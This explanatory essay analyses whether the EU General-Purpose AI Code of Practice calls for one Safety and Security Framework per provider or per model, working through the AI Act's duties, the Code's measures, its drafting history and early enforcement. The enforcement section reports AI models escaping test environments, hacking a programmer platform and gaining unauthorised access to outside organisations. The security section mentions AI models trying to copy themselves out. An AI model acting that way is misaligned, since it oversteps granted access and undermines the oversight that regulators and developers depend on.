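# One Safety and Security Framework per Provider or per Model under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

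## Background on the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages. Part of it concerns companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. To help those companies comply, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security commits to adopting a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a document that sets out how the company assesses the large-scale risks of its most capable models and keeps those risks acceptable.

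The arrangement is simple for a company with one such model, but the best-known developers have several, which raises the question of whether a single Framework can cover them all or each model needs its own. The answer depends partly on legal wording. The rest is closer to an engineering question, since a shared Framework only works if the models are similar in the ways that matter for risk. The Act doesn't answer this question because the Framework comes from the Code, and the Act requires no document of that name.

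### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because generality is hard to measure, officials have used proxies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) pointed to Recital 98 of the Act, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In 2025 the Commission moved to a test based on computing power. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission release reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the threshold is now 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) of training compute,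 and the model must also be able to generate language.

A provider is the company or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has some duties concerning documentation and copyright policy, and providers of the most capable models have additional duties.

Article 51 defines that narrower class. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can decide that a particular model meets this test, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, but a compute threshold is a simpler starting point. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models, is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the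 Commission and may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the class.

These are risks that could spread through a whole society. Signatories of the Code must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

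The classification applies to the model, and the company has duties because of it. If a developer has a large model above the threshold and a small one far below it, only the large one triggers the heavier duties.

### The four duties of Article 55

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a model with systemic risk must do four things:

1. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly.
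2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level.
3. Track, document and report serious incidents.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Each of the four duties in Article 55 falls on the provider and concerns a model, but some are easier to carry out per model and others across the company. Testers generally have to evaluate models one at a time, while a security team guarding servers that hold six models can protect all six with mostly the same work. Incident reporting has elements of both, since one reporting line can serve the whole company but every incident involves a particular model. The drafting of the Code matters so much here partly because Article 55 contains no instruction on which work to organise once per company and which to repeat for each model.

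### The Code and what signing it does

Article 56 of the AI Act, the Code's legal basis, tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office is the Commission's supervisory arm for these models, but the two are legally the same body because the Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

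The Code has three chapters, each written by a different group. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. Besides the Framework, that chapter commits signatories to writing a Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report), which describes a given model's risks, evaluations and mitigations and gives the reasons for releasing it. In a summary published the same month as the chapter, CSET called the Framework "an overarching document" and described the Model Report as something providers compile for each model. That reading supports a single Framework per provider, though CSET was explaining the Code to newcomers and did not argue the point.

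According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code for this purpose until a harmonised European standard exists, but the presumption of conformity comes from complying with the standard. CSET therefore slightly overstates the Code's effect when it writes of a "presumption of conformity", as do other commentators who use similar words. Following the Code gives a signatory good evidence of compliance, but the regulator can still find that evidence insufficient.

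Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same four duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a non-binding account of how the Commission interprets the law, also call for non-signatories to tell the AI Office how they intend to comply. A non-signatory does not have to write a Framework in the Code's sense, and it could organise its documents by model, by product line or in some other way. Still, CSET expected the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators would look for from all providers, which seems right. A non-signatory with an unusual structure would at least have to show that its documents left no gaps between them.

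The Code's text does not appear to have changed since July 2025. The Commission's guidelines page gave no sign of a revised edition in April 2026, and in September the Commission was still offering the Code under its original publication date. In November, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) referred to the "next Code revision" as still to come. The Act, however, changed in July 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which among other things postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. Signatories can discuss questions of interpretation in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to make application of the Code coherent. The Taskforce could probably settle how many Frameworks a provider needs without redrafting the Code.

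### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Framework, therefore has 22 signatories.

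Meta is the most prominent developer missing from the Code's list of signatories. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a year later that it still had not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

The number of signatories, twenty-two, is a poor guide to how many companies need a Framework. Several are small or specialised firms that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class, so the Safety and Security chapter will matter to them only if they later provide one, which they may never do. The Commission refers only to a "small number" of providers. A reasonable guess is around ten worldwide, including those that have not signed, and perhaps a few dozen models, since the leading companies release new ones often and keep older ones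 available. Counting models also takes some care because one model can exist in several versions. If that guess is roughly right, one Framework per provider would mean about ten documents, and one per model would mean several times as many.

The number will also grow as older models come under the duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market after that date, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. A provider whose Framework covers only its recent models may have to extend it to older ones within the year or write a separate one for them.

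### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only cooperate informally with providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has had formal powers under three articles. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if its information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to restricting a model's availability or withdrawing it from the EU market.

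The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and proceedings. For an evaluation, the Commission can require access to source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A provider facing preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. According to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

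Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a provider can be fined just for ignoring an information request or answering it inaccurately. Like the duties, the powers concern both individual models and the provider as a whole. An evaluation or a withdrawal concerns one model, while a fine depends on the whole company's turnover.

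The AI Office used Article 91 within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first batch, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions on Article 55, which according to Mondaq included security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but in October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several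 Chinese firms were among them (*KI-Angriffe*).

Those two American companies had drawn attention over the summer. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and that Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

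Some of the Commission's questions were about particular models. It asked which ones had behaved in this way and how many incidents there had been. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how each provider had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A provider would normally answer that from its Framework. If it had a separate Framework for each model, it would have to show that it had updated every one.

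By early December 2026, the Commission had requested information but had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil-society groups call for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and market removal, and complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

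The companies' obvious defence in any case over the summer's incidents would be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it does, it would scrutinise the companies' general procedures for assessing risk as well as the models that escaped.

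## What the Code asks of the provider and what it asks for each model

The Code draws a similar line between a company's general procedures and its individual models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the safety and security chapter as ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. A signatory makes all ten commitments, so every duty belongs to the provider, but it has to carry out some duties only once and repeat others for each model. For example, it sets up a committee to oversee risk once, but it has to decide for each new model whether to proceed.

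### Sorting the duties

The wording of a measure usually shows which kind of duty it contains. Duties for the whole company tend to mention "their models", and duties that recur tend to mention "the model". The Code contains no official classification by level, but going through the final text measure by measure gives roughly this picture:

| Part of the Code | What the signatory has to do | Level |
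|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Write a Framework with trigger points, acceptance criteria, risk tiers, forecasts and responsibilities | Provider |
| Measure 1.2 | Run light evaluations at the trigger points and a full risk assessment before release | Each model, following the Framework |
| Measure 1.3 | Assess the Framework at least every 12 months and update it | Provider |
| Measure 1.4 | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Provider |
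| Commitments 2 and 3 | Identify and analyse systemic risks | Each model, with some shared research |
| Measure 4.1 | Set acceptance criteria and apply them | Provider for the criteria, each model for the result |
| Measure 4.2 | Decide whether to proceed | Each model |
| Commitment 5 | Put safety mitigations in place | Each model |
| Measure 6.1 | Set a Security Goal | Provider |
| Measure 6.2 | Put security measures in place to meet the goal | Mostly provider |
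| Measures 7.1 to 7.7 | Write, update and submit a Model Report | Each model |
| Commitment 8 | Allocate responsibilities and resources, promote a healthy risk culture | Provider |
| Commitment 9 | Track and report serious incidents | Provider for the process, each incident for the report |
| Measure 10.1 | Keep technical documentation | Mostly each model |
| Measure 10.2 | Publish summaries where necessary | Provider for the Framework, each model for the Model Report |

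A few of the Code's requirements apply partly to the provider and partly to each model. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather "model-independent information" from sources such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews. They use it to analyse the risks of a particular model, but a team that has reviewed the literature on AI-assisted cyberattacks for one model can reuse most of that review for the next. Incident reports must each name the model involved, but a signatory has only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model played a part, and it could hardly meet that deadline without a company-wide system already in place.

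Commitment 6, which covers security, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A company could therefore have a demanding Security Goal for its leading models and an older model that needs no security measures under the Code.

### What goes into the Framework

Under Commitment 1, a signatory's Framework has to take into account the models the signatory is developing, offering on the market or using. This covers more than the Model Reports, which are due only before a model goes on the market. If a company uses a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, the Framework may be the only one of the two documents that covers the model during that time. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 happened during testing, so work outside normal commercial use can matter a good deal.

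Measure 1.1 calls for a high-level description of the company's processes for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation", but it isn't obvious how much of the chapter this includes. The Code's glossary also counts governance measures under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as mitigations, so the Framework should describe, at least briefly, how the company does nearly everything in the chapter, including how it produces its Model Reports. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took the description to cover only Commitments 2 to 6 when it wrote an example Framework, but that reading looks too narrow.

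The measure's list of specific contents includes the trigger points at which the company will run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments. The company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses when it runs, or the tools a model can reach. A rule like "run the automated tests whenever training compute doubles" applies unchanged to each new model, though the company runs the tests separately for each one.

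To set its acceptance criteria, the signatory normally defines tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For risks outside the four that every signatory must consider, it can use other criteria if tiers don't suit. In the Framework, the signatory explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justifies that approach, and describes the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier. If a model reaches a given tier for biological weapons, for instance, the signatory has already described the kind of safeguards it will need.

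The signatory also has to describe whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Signatory Taskforce discussed a related issue on 17 July 2026: "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a provider might advance its own capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. In a company-wide Framework, such a clause would be available for every model unless the company limited it, even though the decision to invoke it would concern one model.

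Commitment 8 supplies another part of the Framework, the description of who is responsible for risk. There are four responsibilities:

- overseeing the company's risk processes
- "owning" the risks, which means managing them and the response to incidents
- supporting and monitoring the people who do so
- providing assurance to the board, or a similar body, that the processes are adequate

A company is presumed to meet Measure 8.1 if it follows a standard arrangement. A board committee oversees risk, executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing it, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. An internal audit function or equivalent supports the person who provides assurance. These roles are simpler for small and medium-sized companies.

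These are mostly facts about a company and would barely change from one model to another. A provider has one board and probably one chief risk officer, so separate Frameworks would repeat the same names. Responsibilities below the executives may vary somewhat, because executives can put operational managers in charge of specific products or areas of research.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It confirms that the allocation of responsibilities has to appear in "providers' Safety and Security Frameworks". Because both nouns are plural, the phrase could mean one Framework per provider or several. The report's method of interpretation is more useful for this question than its wording. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers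 the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect.

The Security Goal belongs at company level too. It specifies which attackers the company's security measures should withstand, given the current and expected capabilities of "their models". The goal has to cover insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out, and capable groups not backed by a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company can phase in the security measures as its models become more capable. The list of contents in Measure 1.1 doesn't mention the Security Goal by name, but Measure 7.3 requires a description of it in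 every Model Report. A company with six models would describe its goal six times, or refer back to a report that the AI Office already has.

Signatories have to keep the Framework up to date and attach a changelog, a version number and a date to each update. They have to give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. In the Code, "confirmed" means only that the document has received the approvals required by the signatory's own governance procedures, not that the AI Office has approved it.

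### What the signatory repeats for each model

A full risk assessment has four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks from the model, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security mitigations and starts again from the first step. It must complete this process at least before placing the model on the market, and again after certain later changes. It can reuse parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

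The analysis is the most model-specific part, since it involves testing what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of harm and monitor the model after release. When it applies its acceptance criteria, it adds a safety margin for uncertainty. For example, the tests may have underestimated the model, or users may get around the safeguards.

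Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may then proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take steps that may include keeping the model off the market, restricting access or recalling it. The Framework describes how the signatory makes this decision, but it can't give the outcome for a model the signatory hasn't yet assessed.

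The Model Report gives the AI Office that answer, along with the evidence. Its main contents are as follows:

1. Measure 7.1 covers the model itself: its architecture, capabilities, training, versions and expected uses, how it differs from the company's other models, and how the company intends it to behave.
2. Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for proceeding. The signatory explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.
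3. Measure 7.3 covers the risk assessment and the mitigations. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
4. Measure 7.4 covers available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having no outside evaluation.
5. Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper.

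Very little of this could go into a Framework without turning it into a second Model Report. Model Reports do contain some information about the provider as well as the model, though. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. An AI Office official who wanted to know a company's plans would therefore need to read the latest Model Report as well as the Framework.

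Model Reports also follow a faster schedule. The signatory must update a report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, for example when further training or new tools change what the model can do. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the signatory must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this six-month update if, for instance, the model hasn't changed or the signatory will release a more capable one in less than a month.

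A signatory must normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market (Measure 7.7). It can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape.

### Duties that only work across models

A company could rewrite the parts of the Framework described so far for each model, with a lot of repetition, but other parts require information about all of its models.

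The forecast in Measure 1.1(2)(c) is the best example. For each systemic risk with tiers, the signatory estimates when one of its models will go beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". Suppose a company has four tiers for cyber offence, and its small model has reached tier 1 and its large model tier 3. The company has to forecast when it expects to have a model beyond tier 3. A separate Framework for the small model would need the same forecast, regardless of when that model might reach tier 2, because the starting point is the highest tier any of the company's models has reached.

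The two models therefore need comparable tiers. If the company measured them on different scales, it would have to convert between the scales before it could identify the highest tier reached by any model. Two Frameworks from the same provider could have different trigger points or safeguards, but for any risk that both models pose, they would need either the same tiers or a clear way to convert one set into the other.

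Measure 1.3 similarly requires the signatory to assess its Framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is no longer adequate. Examples include a change in how the signatory develops models, serious incidents that suggest the risks from "at least one of their models" are unacceptable, and a material change in the risks from "at least one of their models". A problem with one model can therefore require the signatory to assess the whole Framework. If each model had its own Framework, the signatory would, on a literal reading, have to assess whether an incident involving model A had undermined the Framework for model B. That would sometimes be sensible, especially if both models had the same safeguards, but it would be strange as a general rule.

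The assessment is also company-wide. The signatory considers whether its processes are appropriate for the risks from its models, given how it expects to develop, release and use them over the next 12 months. It then reviews any cases in which it failed to follow the Framework.

The Code usually refers to "Signatories" in the plural. Twenty signatories with one model each could also speak of "their models", so that phrase alone is weak evidence. The reference to "any of their existing models" is better evidence, and Measure 10.2 is better still. Under that measure, signatories publish summaries of "their Framework and Model Report(s)" if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They don't need to publish the Framework summary if "all of the Signatory's models" add no material risk over models already accepted as safe. This wording refers to a single signatory with several models,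 and the exemption depends on every one of them. A company with five low-risk models and one high-risk model can't use it for its Framework, though it may be able to keep the five Model Reports unpublished.

### One Model Report for several models

The Code's rule about combining documents applies to Model Reports, not to the Framework. Under Commitment 7, a signatory may write a single report for several models if the way it assesses and mitigates the risks of one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)".

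This condition is fairly strict. Models don't meet it just because they are similar, came out on the same day or would be quicker to cover in a joint report. A pair of models might qualify if one is designed to check the other's outputs and the case for releasing either depends on tests of the pair. Both would have to be models with systemic risk, since a small filter below that threshold wouldn't need a Model Report. A large model and a cheaper model trained from it would be a harder case. The company might rely on the large model's test results to explain the cheaper model's risks, but two reports with a few cross-references would probably be enough.

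Commitment 7 already lets a signatory refer to relevant information it has given the AI Office in other reports or notifications, without meeting the stricter condition for a joint report. This avoids much of the repetition between reports, leaving joint reports for cases where separate ones would be hard to follow. Even in a joint report, the signatory must justify accepting the risks of every model covered.

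The Code needs an exception to let one Model Report cover several models because it normally requires one report per model. Commitment 1 has no such exception for the Framework. The obvious explanation is that one Framework already covers several models. If the Code required a separate Framework for each model, companies with closely related models would need the same exception there.

The exception refers to the processes and measures "for one model", which also suggests that the processes can differ between models covered by the same Framework.

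### What happens when a second model arrives

Two deadlines for the Framework are harder to reconcile with this account, because both refer to "the model" and the Code does not explain how they apply to a company with more than one.

Under Measure 1.1, Signatories must have confirmed the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) of the AI Act and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. The earlier of the two dates applies. If a company notifies the Commission of its first model on 1 March and releases it on 1 June, it must confirm the Framework by 29 March. If it notifies the Commission of a second model on 1 September and releases it on 20 September, the earlier limit for that release is 6 September.

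The simplest interpretation is that the company has already met this deadline, because it confirmed its Framework in March. The tense supports this, since signatories "will have confirmed" the Framework by the relevant date, and this company has. A stricter interpretation would require the company to confirm the Framework again, so the responsible people would have to approve it with the second model in mind. This would have some value, because procedures written for a chatbot in March might not suit a much more autonomous model in September. It is harder to read the deadline as requiring a completely new Framework for the second model, because Measure 1.3 provides for updates with version numbers and changelogs, and the Framework has to take several models into account.

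Under the simple interpretation, the deadline doesn't clearly apply to an update that the second model makes necessary, because Measure 1.3 only requires updates "as appropriate" and without undue delay after a Framework assessment. Other measures still limit when the company can make the update. If the new model has reached the company's highest tier for some risk, the company needs to add a higher tier before it can apply its criteria properly, and it can't release the model until it has found the risks acceptable. The update would therefore have to come before release, though not necessarily two weeks before.

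A signatory has five business days to give the AI Office a confirmed update, so if it confirms the update two weeks before a model's release, the AI Office would normally receive it about a week before the model comes out. If the signatory confirms the update the day before release, the AI Office might not read it until the model is already in use. A cautious signatory would apply the two-week limit to any update that a new model requires.

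The second problem is the timing of Framework assessments. Unless there are grounds to act sooner, a signatory has to carry out an assessment "every 12 months starting from their placing of the model on the market". If a company releases models in January, May and September, this could mean three assessments a year, one for each release. All three would examine the same Framework and largely the same models over the next 12 months, which seems wasteful.

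It could also mean that each release restarts a single clock, but that is hard to believe, because a company that released a new model every few months would never have to do its regular assessment. Under its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and exempting the companies that release models most often would not seem to serve that objective.

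The company in the example doesn't need to know which interpretation is right if it assesses its whole Framework every January, counting from its first release. The May and September models then get their first check less than 12 months after release and another every 12 months after that. As long as 12 months is a maximum interval, which the words "whichever is sooner" suggest, this one yearly assessment is enough even if the 12 months are counted separately for each model. A company with three separate Frameworks could also assess them all in January, but it would have to write three assessments.

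### How the wording changed between drafts

The drafting history gives some support to one Framework per provider, although the clearest statement of this was later dropped. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that this draft had two central documents, one of which was the Framework. The law firm Freshfields described the Framework as containing the signatory's risk management policies, in detail proportionate to the severity of the expected risk, which sounds like a company-wide document. But in another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, providers use the Framework to identify risks from "their GPAI model with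 systemic risk", in the singular. These are law firms' paraphrases, so they can't settle the point.

The drafters asked for comments on open questions in the first draft. There is no good evidence that the number of Frameworks was one of them, but respondents did raise a related issue. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) noted in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that some respondents had found the Framework's scope and structure unclear. The drafters added clarifications and warned that the next draft would probably need more.

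A sentence in Commitment 4 of that second draft, from December 2024, would have answered the question: the Framework "will apply to all" of a signatory's models with systemic risk, whether the signatory develops or deploys them. Commitment 5 then called for a Model Report for each such model on the EU market, as "an instantiation of following their Framework". The Framework contained the general method, and each Model Report documented one application of it. The drafters changed the name from "Safety and Security Report" to "Safety and Security Model Report" to emphasise that each report was for an individual model. They had not yet included the exception for joint reports.

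The second draft required Signatories to prepare "a Framework" before starting the final training run for a model with systemic risk. The same draft expressly applied the Framework to all models, so this deadline evidently used one model's development to set the timing for a company-wide document, rather than requiring a new Framework for every training run. The references to "the model" in the final deadlines probably work the same way.

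*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), from March 2025, no longer included the word "all". Its first safety commitment was to adopt a Framework that would "apply to the Signatories' GPAISRs" (general-purpose AI models with systemic risk). Without some qualification, this wording still most naturally means all of a Signatory's GPAISRs. The drafters had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the Code, among other things, and may have shortened the phrase simply for that reason.

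The final text moved a little further from the December wording. A signatory writes its Framework "taking into account" its models, which is weaker than saying that the Framework applies to them. Still, it seems more likely that the drafters took the company-wide Framework for granted than that they gave it up. Their removal of an explicit rule could fairly be read as leaving the choice to companies, but the rest of the text doesn't fit that reading well. The December draft's forecast was about tiers that the signatory had "not yet reached". The final version compares future models with the highest tier that any existing model has reached, which makes the need to look across models more explicit.

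The drafters also had little reason to think about companies with very many models. In the second draft, they assumed that there would be only a small number of providers and of models with systemic risk. They kept this assumption in the third draft, and information from the AI Office seemed to confirm it. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They proposed keeping the heavier duties for the most advanced models, for instance by updating the threshold. If the number of models grows that much, a rule of one Framework per model would be far more burdensome than the drafters seem to have had in mind.

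### Whether a provider may write several Frameworks

None of this prohibits a signatory from having more than one Framework. The Code always refers to a signatory's Framework in the singular, but it doesn't contain the words "only one". A duty to adopt a policy doesn't normally prevent a company from adopting two. The AI Office would have little reason to object just because a company kept its procedures for image models and coding agents in separate files.

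Commitment 7 expressly permits companies to combine Model Reports, while the Code has no express permission to divide a Framework. This difference seems to be weak evidence that dividing a Framework is prohibited. Combining reports needed permission because it departs from the duty to report on each model, whereas a company that writes two thorough Frameworks might still do everything that Commitment 1 requires.

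The main difficulty is making the separate documents complete. Each would need the company-wide forecast and the allocation of responsibilities, or at least a reference to where the AI Office could find them. The company would have to use compatible tiers, check all the documents after an incident that might affect more than one of them, and make sure that every model it was developing or using internally fell under one of them. It would also need a rule for deciding which Framework applied to a new model that combined the abilities of two older ones. The company could meet these requirements by writing a common part with an annex for each model or family of models, but it would then have one Framework in several files, and the AI Office could reasonably treat it as one.

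The Commission's methods of interpretation lead to much the same conclusion. The ordinary meaning of the text favours one Framework without requiring it, and the surrounding provisions favour it more strongly because several of them compare models. A set of documents that covers every model without gaps would serve the Code's purpose about as well as a single one. Proportionality is a reason not to force companies to write the same procedures many times, but it does not seem to justify forbidding them from doing so voluntarily.

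A company that wants to treat an unusual model differently probably doesn't need a second Framework. It can set extra trigger points for that model, add criteria for a risk that only that model poses, or require stronger safeguards at a given tier because of how it plans to release the model. For risks that the model shares with the company's other models, the tiers must stay comparable, because the company must still be able to say which of its models has reached the highest tier.

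## What counts as one provider and one model

A company can't apply either rule until it knows how many models it has, and its product list doesn't reliably show this. The company may sell one model under several names, or replace a model but keep the product name. The Code also uses the word "model" in more than one sense, so a company can have two models for one purpose and five for another.

### One model in several versions

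Samwald and colleagues define a "model" in the Code's glossary as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. One model can have many versions, such as ones fine-tuned (trained further) for different purposes, connected to different tools or released with different safeguards. Which versions the word "model" covers depends on the context.

When a signatory assesses and mitigates risk, "the model" means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A signatory can't assess only the well-protected version it sells to the public if it also keeps an unprotected one in its laboratory. But when the signatory compares models, "model" means a single version.

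Suppose a company has trained two models, A and B. Model A exists as a chatbot, as a coding agent with access to tools, and as an internal version that never refuses a request. Model B exists as a public version and as one with fewer safeguards for vetted customers. The company has two models and must normally write two Model Reports, each describing the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. For comparisons, each of the five versions counts as a separate model, so whether A is safer than B has no single answer: there are six possible pairs of versions. One Framework per model would mean two Frameworks here, and nothing in the glossary suggests writing one for each of the five versions.

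Without the narrow sense, a company could compare "model A" as a whole with an older model, and it might choose the chatbot for the comparison and leave out the coding agent. But under the narrow sense, the chatbot might seem to qualify for the security exemption for models less capable than a downloadable one, because it refuses to help with cyberattacks and so scores badly on hacking tests. A thief who stole its weights could train the refusals away within days. The comparison is therefore best read as concerning what a version can do once skilled testers have drawn out its abilities. The Code already asks signatories to measure capabilities this way in their evaluations.

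Treating tools as a difference between versions keeps the number of models low, but it makes it hard to tell where one version ends and the next begins. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act tacitly assumes that models and systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment", and that this assumption becomes brittle for agents that act and adapt on their own. For example, a coding agent's customers might connect new tools every week. Counting a new version each time would be absurd, yet some of those tools could change the risk a great deal. The Code handles this by requiring signatories to update the Model Report, which works reasonably well for tools the signatory provides and less well for tools it doesn't know about.

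### Where a model begins and ends

The glossary doesn't explain when a developer's further work on a model produces a new one. Signatories have to look for that in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, and the recitals of the Code's safety chapter require the chapter to be read in accordance with AI Office guidance.

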